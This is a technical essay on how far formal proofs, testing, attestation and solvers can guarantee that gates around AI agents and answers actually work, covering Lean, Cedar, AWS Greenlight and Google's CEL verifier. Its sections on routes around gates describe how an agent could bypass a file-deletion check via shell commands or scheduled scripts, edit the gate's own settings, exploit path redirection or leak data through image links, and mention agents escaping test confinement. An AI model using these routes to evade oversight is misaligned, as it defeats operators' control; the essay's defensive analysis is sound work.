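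Exchangeability fails if the operator moves the gate to a new kind of document, or if the generator rewrites an answer in response to a block. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) shows that a change in how the operator runs the model can also break it, even when the tasks stay the same. Some methods allow for a change in the mix of cases, but they need further assumptions. The guarantee for one algorithm in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) depends on another model, a classifier that must reliably estimate which group a case belongs to.

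Koomullil conjectures that no system can prove its own confidence scores calibrated without labeled data from outside or an assumption about the distribution of cases. Scores are calibrated if, for example, 90 percent of the answers with a score of 0.9 are right.

An example shows why this is plausible. Suppose a system reads identical records at two hospitals and writes identical answers, each with a confidence of 0.9. At one hospital 90 percent of the answers are right, but at the other, where the records contain more mistakes, only half are. Because the system has seen the same data at both, any proof it could build from those data would apply to both, but the proof's conclusion would be false at the second. Koomullil leaves the statement as a conjecture because a rigorous general version is unfinished.

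Labels from other models aren't fully adequate for measuring an oracle's error rate. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) compared eight judges on whether a source supports a claim and found no statistically clear difference between them. But six language models produced the reference labels, so if those models and a judge make the same mistake, the test counts the judge's verdict as correct.

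### Koomullil's schedule for testing the oracles

For each of the five persistent oracles, Koomullil specifies the evidence that an operator should keep:

| What the oracle asserts | Evidence to keep | Inputs it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Rewordings keep or change meaning as labeled | Labeled test set of rewordings | Texts like the paraphrasing model's training data, declared kinds of edit |
| Support and contradiction scores are right | Test cases from the same field, agreement with expert labels | Documents from the tested field, passages of the usual length |
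| Atomic claims match the answer | Share of test answers that pass the reconstruction check | Answers up to a set length, vocabulary of the field |
| Confidence in reasoning steps is not too high | Test chains of reasoning, agreement with human grades | Chains up to a set length, familiar styles of reasoning |
| Repeated samples are independent | Log of the random seeds and the model's state | Random sampling with nothing carried over between samples |

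The schedule requires testing the scoring model every month, and the paraphrasing model every quarter and whenever it is replaced. Every call must come with evidence that the samples are independent.

This is much better than a bare assumption, but it isn't enough to establish an error rate, because the table sets no sample size or maximum miss rate. To show with 95 percent confidence that m is below 1 percent, an operator needs 299 bad answers with no misses. If 10 percent of answers are bad, experts would have to read about 3,000 randomly chosen answers every month to find that many.

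Agreement with experts is also the wrong measure. If documents contradict 5 percent of claims, a model that never reports a contradiction agrees with the experts 95 percent of the time but misses every contradiction. The pass rate of the reconstruction check has a similar weakness, because it measures how often the canonicalizer accepts the result, not how often a claim is missing.

The test schedule for the scoring model doesn't require a new test when the generator changes, although Iyengar's results suggest that such a change can multiply the miss rate. Even the monthly test may not reveal the problem if its cases still come from the old generator. Each change of generator should therefore trigger a test of the scoring model on the new generator's mistakes.

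Testing each oracle separately also leaves π and the shared errors unknown. It would help to have experts read a random sample of the answers the gate has released. If none of 299 sampled answers is bad, the operator can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 1 percent of released answers are bad, without estimating π, m or f. This result, too, holds only until the questions, models or documents change.

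Even experts may not agree closely enough to establish an error rate of 1 percent. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), two people who labeled the same 49 claims agreed on 87.8 percent of them. Three model judges agreed with one labeler on 90.1 to 95.0 percent of that person's sample, and with the other on 80.4 to 90.2 percent. When people differ this much about which claims are supported, an operator first needs a written rule for what counts as a bad answer and a way to settle disputes.

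## Whether the running program is the one that was proved

An oracle's error rate limits how many bad answers get through only if the running gate follows the rule in the theorem. The theorem is about a definition in Lean, but the running gate is machine code, often compiled from another language. It also gets its inputs through a parser and an operating system that the theorem doesn't cover.

Even a close copy of the definition can behave differently. Here is a gate that adds up contradicted and contested weight in whole units, first with Lean's natural numbers and then with 8-bit numbers, which can hold only the values 0 to 255:

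```lean
def gate (contradicted contested limit : Nat) : Bool :=
  decide (contradicted + contested ≤ limit)

def gate8 (contradicted contested limit : UInt8) : Bool :=
  decide (contradicted + contested ≤ limit)

example : gate 200 100 50 = false := by decide
example : gate8 200 100 50 = true := by decide
```

The true total is 300, over the limit of 50. In 8 bits the sum wraps around to 300 − 256 = 44, so the second gate releases the answer. The theorems about `gate` are still true, but they don't apply to `gate8`. Overflow is rarer with the 32 or 64 bits that most programs use, but an attacker who can influence the weights may still cause it.

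### What testers found in verified software

In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues published a study of IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems that spread data over several machines and have machine-checked proofs. By reading and testing the code, they found 16 faults. Eleven were in the unproved layer that connects the verified program to the network and the disk. In Verdi, for example, a mistake in how this layer packed requests into messages let a client insert extra commands. Three faults were in specifications. The other two were in the tools that ran the proof checks, and one of these faults could cause a tool to treat a prover crash as a success. The study found no faults in the proved protocols.

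An earlier study, *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), allows a fairer comparison because it ran the same tests on verified and unverified software. Xuejun Yang and colleagues generated random C programs, compiled each with several compilers, and looked for differences in the results. One of the compilers was CompCert, which comes with a proof that the compiled program behaves like the source.

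They found eight faults in the code that CompCert generated. Six came from its front end, which nobody had verified at the time. One of these made CompCert treat −1 as a huge positive number in a comparison. The other two came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. The assembler, the next program in the chain, rejected the resulting code. The other compilers all had faults in their optimizing stages, but they found none in CompCert's after about six years of processor time.

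In 2026, Kiran Gopinathan reported a similar test of lean-zip, a compression library that AI agents had written and verified in Lean. An AI agent ran more than 100 million test inputs through it and found two faults. One was in Lean's runtime, where a miscalculated array size could let a program write past the end of its memory. The other was in the library's unverified parser for archive files, which used a size stated in the file without checking it and could crash trying to reserve that much memory.

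| Software | Faults | In the proved part | In the specification | In the surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar | 16 | 0 | 3 | 13 |
| CompCert, generated code | 8 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| lean-zip | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Finding no faults in the proved parts is good evidence that proofs remove most faults from the code they cover, and that testers should concentrate on the rest, though it doesn't show that the proved parts have none. Fonseca and colleagues built a test kit for the boundary between proved and unproved code, and it could automatically detect 13 of their 16 faults.

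In an answer gate, that boundary includes the parser that turns the scoring model's reply into numbers. If the reply lacks a contradiction score and the parser fills in zero, the gate treats the claim as uncontradicted. Koomullil's requirement that the three scores add up to 1 would catch this, unless the parser also rescaled the other two to add up to 1. Some projects state where their proofs stop. *Verified Pauli-Product Measurement Compilation for Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation* (2026), which describes a compiler for quantum computers, audits the axioms of 1,476 Lean theorems but lists the parser for its input language as trusted and unverified. If that parser misreads a program, the compiler will correctly translate the misread version instead of the program the user wrote.

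The formal model can also differ from the design on paper. For PerMIT's memory gate, Jiang and colleagues list ten such differences. For two optional features, the proofs cover only the gate itself, not the features' integration with the rest of the system. Jiang and colleagues also corrected the specification while writing the proofs in Lean.

### Comparing a program with its model

Cedar is Amazon's language for writing authorization policies, which state who may do what to which resource. A request is allowed only if some rule permits it and no rule forbids it. The production program is written in Rust, but Amazon's engineers also wrote a smaller version in Lean and proved theorems about it, for instance that a matching "forbid" rule always overrides a "permit" rule.

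Differential random testing compares the Lean model with the Rust program. A test program generates a policy, a request and some data about users and resources, runs both versions on them, and reports any difference.

*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen et al., 2024) reports that trying to prove theorems revealed four faults, all in the validator, which checks a policy for type errors before use. Random testing, including tests of stated properties, revealed another 21 in various parts of Cedar. A failed proof can expose a design fault shared by the model and the production program, which comparing the two would miss. The comparison finds faults that exist only in the production program, which no proof about the model can reveal.

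Whether the tests find a mistake depends on how the program generates the inputs. Suppose a programmer copies the gate into Rust and writes "less than" where the model has "at most". The two versions disagree only when the refuted weight equals the limit. If the generator draws both numbers from a million equally likely values, they are equal once in a million tests on average, and a million independent tests have a 37 percent chance of missing the mistake. If it draws them from ten values, 100 tests will almost certainly find it. Amazon's generators are more likely to produce policies, requests and data that fit together, because a random policy would rarely apply to a random request.

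Even if the production program and the proved one have agreed on a long run of inputs, that gives little protection against an attacker who searches for the one input that the production program wrongly accepts.

### Translating the code into Lean

Developers can generate the model from the production code instead of writing it by hand. Klaus and colleagues, of the company Runtime Verification, did this for cryptographic code in Rust with two translation tools, Aeneas and Hax. Aeneas turns each Rust function into a Lean function that can return a result, fail, or run forever. Every addition that could overflow becomes an operation that might fail, so proving that the function returns the right result requires proving that no overflow occurs. This requirement would have exposed the problem in `gate8`.

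One of their proofs covers a function with 13 such operations on 64-bit numbers. The theorem assumes that all inputs are smaller than a prime p and that p² is at most 2⁶⁴ − 1, so the product of any two inputs fits into 64 bits. They proved that under these conditions nothing overflows and the result matches the mathematical formula.

But the function in that proof isn't quite the production code. Aeneas could not translate the original, which works with many number types, so Klaus and colleagues rewrote it for one type. They call the two versions semantically equivalent, but no Lean theorem proves this. The tools also can't translate calls to outside libraries, and the pipeline doesn't handle "unsafe" Rust, which bypasses some of the language's memory checks. The translators can also be wrong. Klaus and colleagues cite an independent analysis that found differences between Hax's output and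 the behavior of some Rust programs, and they used Hax only for simpler functions.

Under "What was proved", the table of results lists six theorems about a function that schedules rounds of a cryptographic check, but according to the text, four of them still contain `sorry`. An AI prover completed the other two. One of those two, as printed, covers only calls without an optional input, although the function treats calls with that input differently. An axiom audit would reveal the four missing proofs but not the missing case, which can be found only by reading the theorem.

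*Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) also uses Aeneas. Its proofs are about the translated Lean program and hold even if the translation is wrong, while differential testing provides evidence that the translation behaves like the Rust source. Microsoft uses Aeneas for new code in SymCrypt, its cryptographic library. According to Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code*, the developers also turn the published standard for each algorithm into a Lean specification and prove that the translated code meets it.

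A gate that adds weights and compares the total with a limit uses few Rust features and should be easy to translate. The operator still has to trust the translator and the Rust compiler.

### Proving the compiled program

Developers can avoid having to trust the compiler by proving theorems about its output. Such a theorem states that running the bytes of the compiled file has the required effect, given a formal description of how each processor instruction changes the registers and memory. If a compiler mistake prevents that effect, the proof fails.

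This takes much longer proofs. *SafeJIT* (2026) verifies a just-in-time compiler, a program that produces machine code while it runs, for RISC-V and x86-64 processors. The two proofs contain about 485,000 lines of Lean for 6,500 lines of C, or 34 lines of proof per line of C for RISC-V and 41 for x86-64. At these ratios, a 200-line gate would need roughly 7,000 to 8,000 lines of proof for one kind of processor, though a gate is simpler than a compiler and might need fewer. The proofs concern one particular compiled file, so any change to the program requires new work. *SafeJIT* limits this work by compiling each code generator as a separate function, so after a change Lean mostly rechecks the proof for the function that changed.

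In November 2026, Google DeepMind applied the method to libsignal, the library that encrypts messages in the Signal app. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how people and an AI agent wrote the specifications and other agents searched for proofs. A proof counts only if Lean's kernel checks it against the approved specification. The theorems cover properties such as forward secrecy (someone who steals today's keys can't read earlier messages) and post-compromise security (the conversation can become secret again after a theft). The work took four weeks, according to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026). The researchers also put two old faults back into the code, and the system proved each faulty version insecure. This is useful evidence that the specifications are not empty, although it covers only two known faults.

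The proofs are about 6.5 million lines long. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* attributes 1.2 million of these to the reasoning about the protocol and 5.3 million to the link with the machine code. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, announced "over three million lines", so the counts may not include the same files. Besides the kernel, which checks all of these lines, people have to trust at least the following:

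- About 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the AArch64 processor, the type found in most phones. This is far less than the proofs but still the length of a long book, and an omission like the one in CompCert's description of PowerPC could invalidate a theorem's link to the real machine.
- The low-level cryptographic components. According to Libnanews' *Signal*, they enter the proofs as contracts and assumptions about what they do.
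- The match between the tested program and the one in use. ETV Bharat describes the proofs as reaching the exact code that runs on devices, but EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) gives a narrower scope. The proofs cover a small test program built around the library for one-to-one messaging, not all of libsignal. The app on a phone is a different compiled file.

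The researchers wrote, in a passage of their paper quoted by Tom's Hardware, that most of their effort went into specifications. That may be good news for gates with simple rules, since AI provers can now do much of the work of connecting a rule to machine code. It helps less with a rule such as "block harmful advice", which nobody knows how to specify.

### Showing which gate ran

A user of a remote service can't see which program produced an answer. The operator may have proved one gate and deployed another, or switched the gate off. Remote attestation addresses this with a secure enclave, a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) applies remote attestation to gates around agents.

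The developer publishes the gate's code, and the enclave hashes the program when it loads. The developer's private agent loads afterwards, and the program passes the agent's inputs and outputs through the gate. For each response, the enclave signs a document containing the program's hash and a hash of the user's input and the response. The user calculates the expected program hash from the published code, checks that both hashes in the document match, and checks the signature with the hardware provider's public key.

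Jin and colleagues tested whether this detects tampering. It caught all 10 changes to the gate's code and all 200 other changes, 100 to the signed document and 100 to the response. Running the system in an enclave made it 34 percent slower on average, and the rented machine cost $0.192 an hour instead of about $0.01. Users also have to trust the cloud provider, Amazon in this test, to measure the program correctly and protect the signing keys.

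A valid signature doesn't show that the gate's verdict was right, because an attestation looks the same either way. In the same tests, a gate using the model Llama Guard 3 missed 46 percent of unsafe content and wrongly flagged 11 percent of safe content. A fact-checking gate missed 19 percent of false answers and wrongly flagged 39 percent of true ones.

Because the gate's code is public, a dishonest developer can also test attacks on it in private until a misleading answer passes. Each response gets its own signature, so the developer can generate many attested responses and show only the most convenient one.

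The oracle may also lie outside the enclave. The program in the enclave called Llama Guard 3 over the internet, on an outside service. The program can check that it has reached the right service, but the attestation doesn't cover the model that the service ran. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) aims to provide that missing assurance with cryptographic proofs that an AI service ran the model it claims. It lists among its unfinished work the link between the program that builds these proofs and the abstract system in its theorems.

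Attestation would be most useful together with a proof about a compiled file. If the proof covers exactly the bytes that the enclave measures, the user can check that the theorem is about the program that handled the request. If the proof is about a Lean model and the attestation is of a Python program, neither shows that the program matches the model.

### Routes around the gate

Even if an operator has proved the compiled gate and can show that it is running, an agent can still do harm by a route that doesn't pass through it. The system must therefore check every access to every protected object, a requirement that Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder named complete mediation in 1975.

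A file-deletion gate can be easy to bypass. The gate checks each call to the tool `delete_file`, but an agent that can also run shell commands can delete the same file with `rm`. If the operator removes the shell, the agent may still be able to write a script that deletes the file when a scheduled job runs it. The theorem about `delete_file` remains true in both cases because it only describes calls that reach the gate.

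The agent might also reach the gate's own files. If it can edit the list of preconditions or restart the gate with different settings, it can get through even though the gate correctly enforces the rule it was given. Jin and colleagues warn that an agent inside the enclave that can execute arbitrary commands might bypass the guardrail while the attestation remains valid. They suggest restricting the developer's part to prompts that can't execute as code.

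A path's target can also change between the check and the action. The gate may check that a path leads to an old draft, but another process may redirect the path to a contract before the deletion runs. The system then deletes a file the gate did not check. To prevent this, the program has to keep a reference to the object it checked and act on that reference, or lock the object until the action finishes.

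Answer gates can be bypassed in their own ways. If the interface shows text while the model is still writing, the user may read a dangerous sentence before the gate has checked the answer. An answer can also contain an image link with private data in its address, and a browser that loads the image sends that data to an attacker's server.

The usual remedy is to make the gate the only component that can act. The agent runs in a sandbox without passwords or network access, and the gate runs in a separate process that holds the credentials for each tool. A database rejects the agent's direct requests because they lack a valid key. The operating system, the firewall and the database enforce this arrangement, so the operator has to test them too. Several times in 2026, AI agents reached real systems outside the test environments to which developers had meant to confine them.

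Some routes can't be closed this way without making the agent useless. A programming agent has to write code, and people later run that code on machines the gate doesn't control. Tom's Hardware similarly says that the proof of Signal's encryption library probably wouldn't catch malicious code added to the app to copy messages before they are encrypted. A gate on the agent's tools can restrict which files the agent edits, but somebody still has to review the code before it runs elsewhere.

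## Commercial policy gates checked by solvers

In December 2026, Amazon Web Services (AWS) announced AWS Greenlight, a service that checks an agent's tool calls from outside the agent and blocks calls that break a rule. Greenlight is still in preview. ITWeb reports that Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, told the launch audience that the service's proofs leave "no chance of misinterpretation" and no way for an agent to break a rule it has been given.

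Such claims rely on automated reasoning, in which a program works out whether a statement follows from given rules and facts. The program is usually a solver, and users have to trust different things when they rely on a solver than when they rely on Lean's kernel.

### From company documents to blocked calls

Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* describes how Greenlight works. A team selects materials such as procedures, security standards and logs of past tool calls, and a language model drafts rules from them. Automated reasoning then flags rules that conflict with each other and finds ways the agent could reach resources it isn't approved to access. Before accepting a change, the team can see which scenarios and recorded calls the change would block. A gateway or sandbox then checks each call against the approved rules. Greenlight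 also blocks every tool and network destination that the team has not allowed.

Checking a single call can be very simple. VentureBeat gives an example from Policy in AgentCore, an earlier AWS service, in which an agent may refund up to $100 and must pass larger refunds to a person. The gate can stop a $140 refund by comparing it with the limit, without a theorem prover. Automated reasoning is useful before run time, for questions about every possible call, such as whether some combination of rules would allow a $140 refund. Tether also proves properties of the policy in advance and simply evaluates the rules at run time.

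According to ITWeb, Greenlight also infers rules from agents' past behavior, to capture unwritten practices. But that behavior includes mistakes. If an agent has always issued refunds without asking for a receipt, a rule inferred from its log may permit that, and the people who approve the rules have to notice the error.

### One rule in a solver

Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) announced a framework for checking rules in its Common Expression Language (CEL), a small language for conditions that are true or false. The framework uses the solver Z3. In one example, an engineer assumes that every request arrives on a port, a numbered channel for network traffic, that is either above 1024 or at most 80:

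```
request.port > 1024 || request.port <= 80
```

The symbol `||` means "or". To find out whether the condition holds for every port, one asks the solver for a port where it fails. In the solver's input language, the question looks like this:

```
(declare-const port Int)
(assert (not (or (> port 1024) (<= port 80))))
(check-sat)
```

The condition fails only when both comparisons are false, which happens for any port from 81 to 1024. Google's verifier returns 81.

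Suppose the engineer replaces 1024 with 80. A port p that breaks the new condition would have to satisfy both 80 − p ≥ 0 and p − 80 > 0. Adding these gives 0 > 0, which is impossible, so the solver reports that no such port exists. This counts as a proof, and it covers infinitely many integers without checking them one by one. For longer rules, a solver also tries combinations of true and false for the comparisons. When a few of these values conflict, it rules out every combination that contains them.

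The new condition is true of every port, so a gate that used it to admit requests would admit all of them. Proving that an assumption about the inputs always holds is useful, but a guardrail that always returns true is worthless. The engineer also can't tell from the counterexample, 81, whether requests on port 81 should be allowed.

Google's text describes a low port as "under 80", but the formula also includes 80. The solver cannot detect this difference because it receives only the formula. Both versions fail the check, and 81 is a counterexample to both, so the engineer cannot tell from the result that the text and the formula disagree.

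Another of Google's examples is closer to what a gate needs because it states what must never happen. A policy decides which workloads (programs submitted to run on a company's machines) to admit. The engineer asks the verifier to assume that a request has no approval and doesn't come from an administrator, and to prove that the policy rejects it. The verifier finds a counterexample, a privileged workload in production that the policy would admit because its first rule doesn't require approval. Once the engineer fixes the rule, the proof should succeed. The proof still assumes that the field `has_approval` is correct, so a program that sets it wrongly can get an unapproved workload admitted. The proof would also succeed if the engineer's assumptions contradicted each other, whatever the policy allowed.

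Google says its verifier examines nested data only to a depth that the user sets, so a result that relies on this limit covers only that depth, even though Google promises "mathematical certainty across the infinite spectrum of inputs". If a possible fault depends on a custom function that the verifier can't model, the result is "Inconclusive". Google chose this so that false alarms wouldn't stop automated builds. The fault may still be real, so a team that wants a guarantee has to treat "Inconclusive" as a failure.

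### When the solver finds nothing

Anyone can confirm a counterexample such as 81 by putting it into the rule. A report that no counterexample exists is harder to confirm, because it looks the same if a fault made the solver skip a case. The user therefore has to trust the whole solver, including its search, arithmetic and shortcuts for simplifying formulas, which is far more code than Lean's kernel.

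The solver can remove most of this burden by printing its reasons. For the port rule, the instruction "add these two inequalities" is enough. A small checker can carry out the addition and arrive at 0 > 0 without searching for anything. Lean's `omega` tactic works in this way:

```lean
example (port : Int) : port > 80 ∨ port ≤ 80 := by omega
```

`omega` finds the proof and the kernel checks it, so nobody has to trust `omega`. Some large solvers, including cvc5, can also write out proofs, although these can be much longer than the original formula. Google says its framework gives auditors "clear proof of compliance", but the announcement describes only verdicts and counterexamples, and an auditor who reruns the check still has to trust Z3.

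The program that turns a rule into a formula can also be wrong. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) addresses this problem for Cedar, Amazon's policy language, with a set of Lean programs that translate policies into formulas and turn a solver's answers back into example requests. Torlak proved that the translation preserves the policies' meaning. The proofs revealed subtle bugs in how the translator simplified formulas and handled errors.

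One of the resulting theorems covers an analysis that checks whether a set of policies denies every request. It states that if the solver is correct and the analysis reports success, Cedar denies every well-formed request of the kind examined. A companion theorem states that if the solver is correct, any counterexample the analysis reports is a real request that the policies allow. The Lean code that connects to the solver is 566 lines long and has no proof, and Torlak labels it "trusted".

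| Step | Google's CEL verifier | Cedar with SymCert | Gate proved in Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| From English to a formal rule | A person or a model | A person or a model | A person or a model |
| From the rule to a formula | Google's translator | A translator proved correct in Lean | No separate formula |
| Showing that no counterexample exists | Z3 | A solver such as cvc5 | Lean's kernel |

Torlak's approach takes a moderate amount of work. The SymCert programs have 2,239 lines and their proofs have 21,747, which took about 505 hours to write. With this groundwork in place, Torlak modeled and proved five analyses for an AWS service in one working day. The service runs a Rust version of the analyses, which AWS tests daily against the Lean version. A demonstration tool built on the Lean analyses found possible mistakes in three of eight published example applications.

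AWS uses Cedar for Policy in AgentCore. Help Net Security describes Greenlight without naming its rule language, so SymCert's theorems may or may not apply to Greenlight.

### Two translations from English

AWS also sells Automated Reasoning checks, a gate on an AI assistant's answers. AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) demonstrates the service with a policy document on mortgage approval. The service turns the document into variables, such as the down payment and the credit score, and rules that relate them. When the assistant answers a customer, the service translates the question and answer into logic and checks them against the rules. The outcome is "valid" if the answer is correct under the rules, "invalid" if it is not, and "satisfiable" if it could be either, depending on unstated facts.

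These two translations, one of the document and one of the answer, are the product's oracle. Suppose the document requires a down payment of at least 20 percent for a conventional mortgage, and the assistant tells a customer with 15 percent that they qualify for one. If the answer is translated correctly, it contradicts the rule and the solver finds it invalid. If the translation records the mortgage as insured instead of conventional, the rule doesn't apply and the solver finds no contradiction. If the model dropped the 20 percent rule when it translated the document, the solver will miss every answer that breaks it. The solver reasons correctly in all three cases.

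Replacing the solver with Lean's kernel wouldn't stop a language model from misreading the policy. *interwhen* (2026) describes a system in which a model writes a specification from a policy, then writes a Lean program and a proof that the program meets the specification. If the model misreads the policy, the proof shows only that the program meets the wrong specification.

To check the translation, AWS customers can write test questions with expected results and set a minimum confidence for translating each answer. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025) announced tests that the service generates from the source document. These save work, but if the service makes the same mistake about a clause in both the rule and the test, the test passes. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policies now include references to the source document* (2026) announced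 links from each rule to the source text, which give better protection because a person can compare the two. To find a clause that never became a rule, the reviewer has to start from the document and check that each clause has a rule.

### Where the 99 percent comes from

The launch post says the checks deliver "up to 99% verification accuracy". It names no test, dataset or sample size, and "up to" gives the best case instead of the average.

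The figure probably comes from AWS's own research. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that translates policies and statements into logic, and *VERAFI* (2025) reports that the product implements this approach. According to *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026), the system exceeded 99 percent "soundness" on its makers' benchmarks, meaning that it very rarely accepted an invalid statement. The link between the figure and this research is an inference, because the product post appeared three months before the Bayless paper and doesn't cite it.

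If the figure measures soundness, "accuracy" is a misleading name, because a checker that never marked any answer valid would also be perfectly sound. A buyer also needs to know how many correct answers the checker recognizes as valid and how it performs on the buyer's own documents.

Even a true accuracy of 99 percent would leave many errors in heavy use. On stage, Garman argued that an agent with an error rate of 0.1 percent has only about a 35 percent chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error. That calculation assumes that errors are independent. On the same assumption, 100 checks that are each 99 percent accurate have a 37 percent chance of all being right.

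*Beyond Solver Verdicts* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026), a paper partly from AWS, examines translation errors that a solver's verdict doesn't reveal. The researchers collected 950 translations of 197 problems, each with a reference translation. They used Z3 to check whether the two were equivalent, by searching for a case where either one is true and the other false. In 260 translations (27 percent), the verdict matched the reference's but the formulas were not equivalent. "Under 80" and "at most 80" in the port example differ in this way. The 27 percent depends on how the researchers put the collection together, so it isn't an error rate for AWS's product, but it shows that a matching verdict is weak evidence of a faithful translation.

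They then trained a language model to spot such errors from the problem and the translation alone. Given one faithful and one unfaithful translation, it scored the faithful one higher 96.1 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Comparing five translations and trusting those that agree achieved only 86.3 percent, probably because a model often repeats the same misreading. Some test problems had appeared in the training data, but the result without them was 95.5 percent. The detector is useful for choosing which doubtful translations to send to a person. However, it is one more oracle, and its scores measure agreement with a reference that may itself be wrong.

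*FOL-Proof* (2026) tries to certify translations with fixed rules instead of a second model. It uses the rules to derive possible readings of a sentence and accepts a formula only if it is equivalent to one of them. This is more predictable, but the guarantee assumes that people would accept every derived reading.

### What AWS says the proof covers

AWS's claims have varied. In *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024), AWS promised "verifiable proof" that a model's response is accurate. In PYMNTS's *AWS Turns to Ancient Logic to Tackle Modern AI's Hallucinations*, Mike Miller, a product director at AWS, spoke of "100% verifiable truth" and used the Pythagorean theorem as his example. By June 2026, AWS acknowledged in *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) that the quality of the results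 depends on how well the customer's policy is defined.

TechRadar's *'It's truly unlike anything else out there today'* quotes AWS's launch announcement that agents under Greenlight "can be trusted with even high-stakes tasks". But in *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí*, Shawn Bice, the AWS vice president responsible for AI services, told the Czech magazine Computertrends that the proof holds only for the policies and the system that the customer has specified and modeled. He added that there is no single solution to AI safety and that customers share responsibility for it because they choose the rules.

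Bice's version is the accurate one. The second half of Garman's sentence is defensible, because no call can break a rule as written if every call passes through the gate and the gate evaluates its rules correctly. But nothing about how the service works supports the first half, that there is no chance of misinterpretation, because a language model drafts the rules from ordinary documents. Oracle says explicitly that its own policy checks do not prove that the model or the whole agentic system is correct.

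Bice suggested that an airline could give its agent the rule never to leave a passenger stranded. A gate can't evaluate "stranded", so the airline has to replace it with a condition on recorded facts, such as having a confirmed replacement flight before the agent cancels a booking. That condition would still allow a replacement that leaves four days later. Automated reasoning could find that the agent might cancel two connecting flights and replace only one, but only if the model of the system includes connections.

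People then find it hard to judge whether the drafted rules mean what the company wants. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025) asked people to review changes to access policies. On the hardest part of the task, their accuracy was 39 percent without help and 93 percent with a tool that gave a readable description of which requests a policy allows. Greenlight's preview helps reviewers find rules that are too strict by showing which scenarios and past calls a change would block. To catch rules that are too loose, which block nothing in the preview, reviewers depend on Greenlight's search for unwanted paths. That search works only if somebody has defined the agent's approved access correctly.
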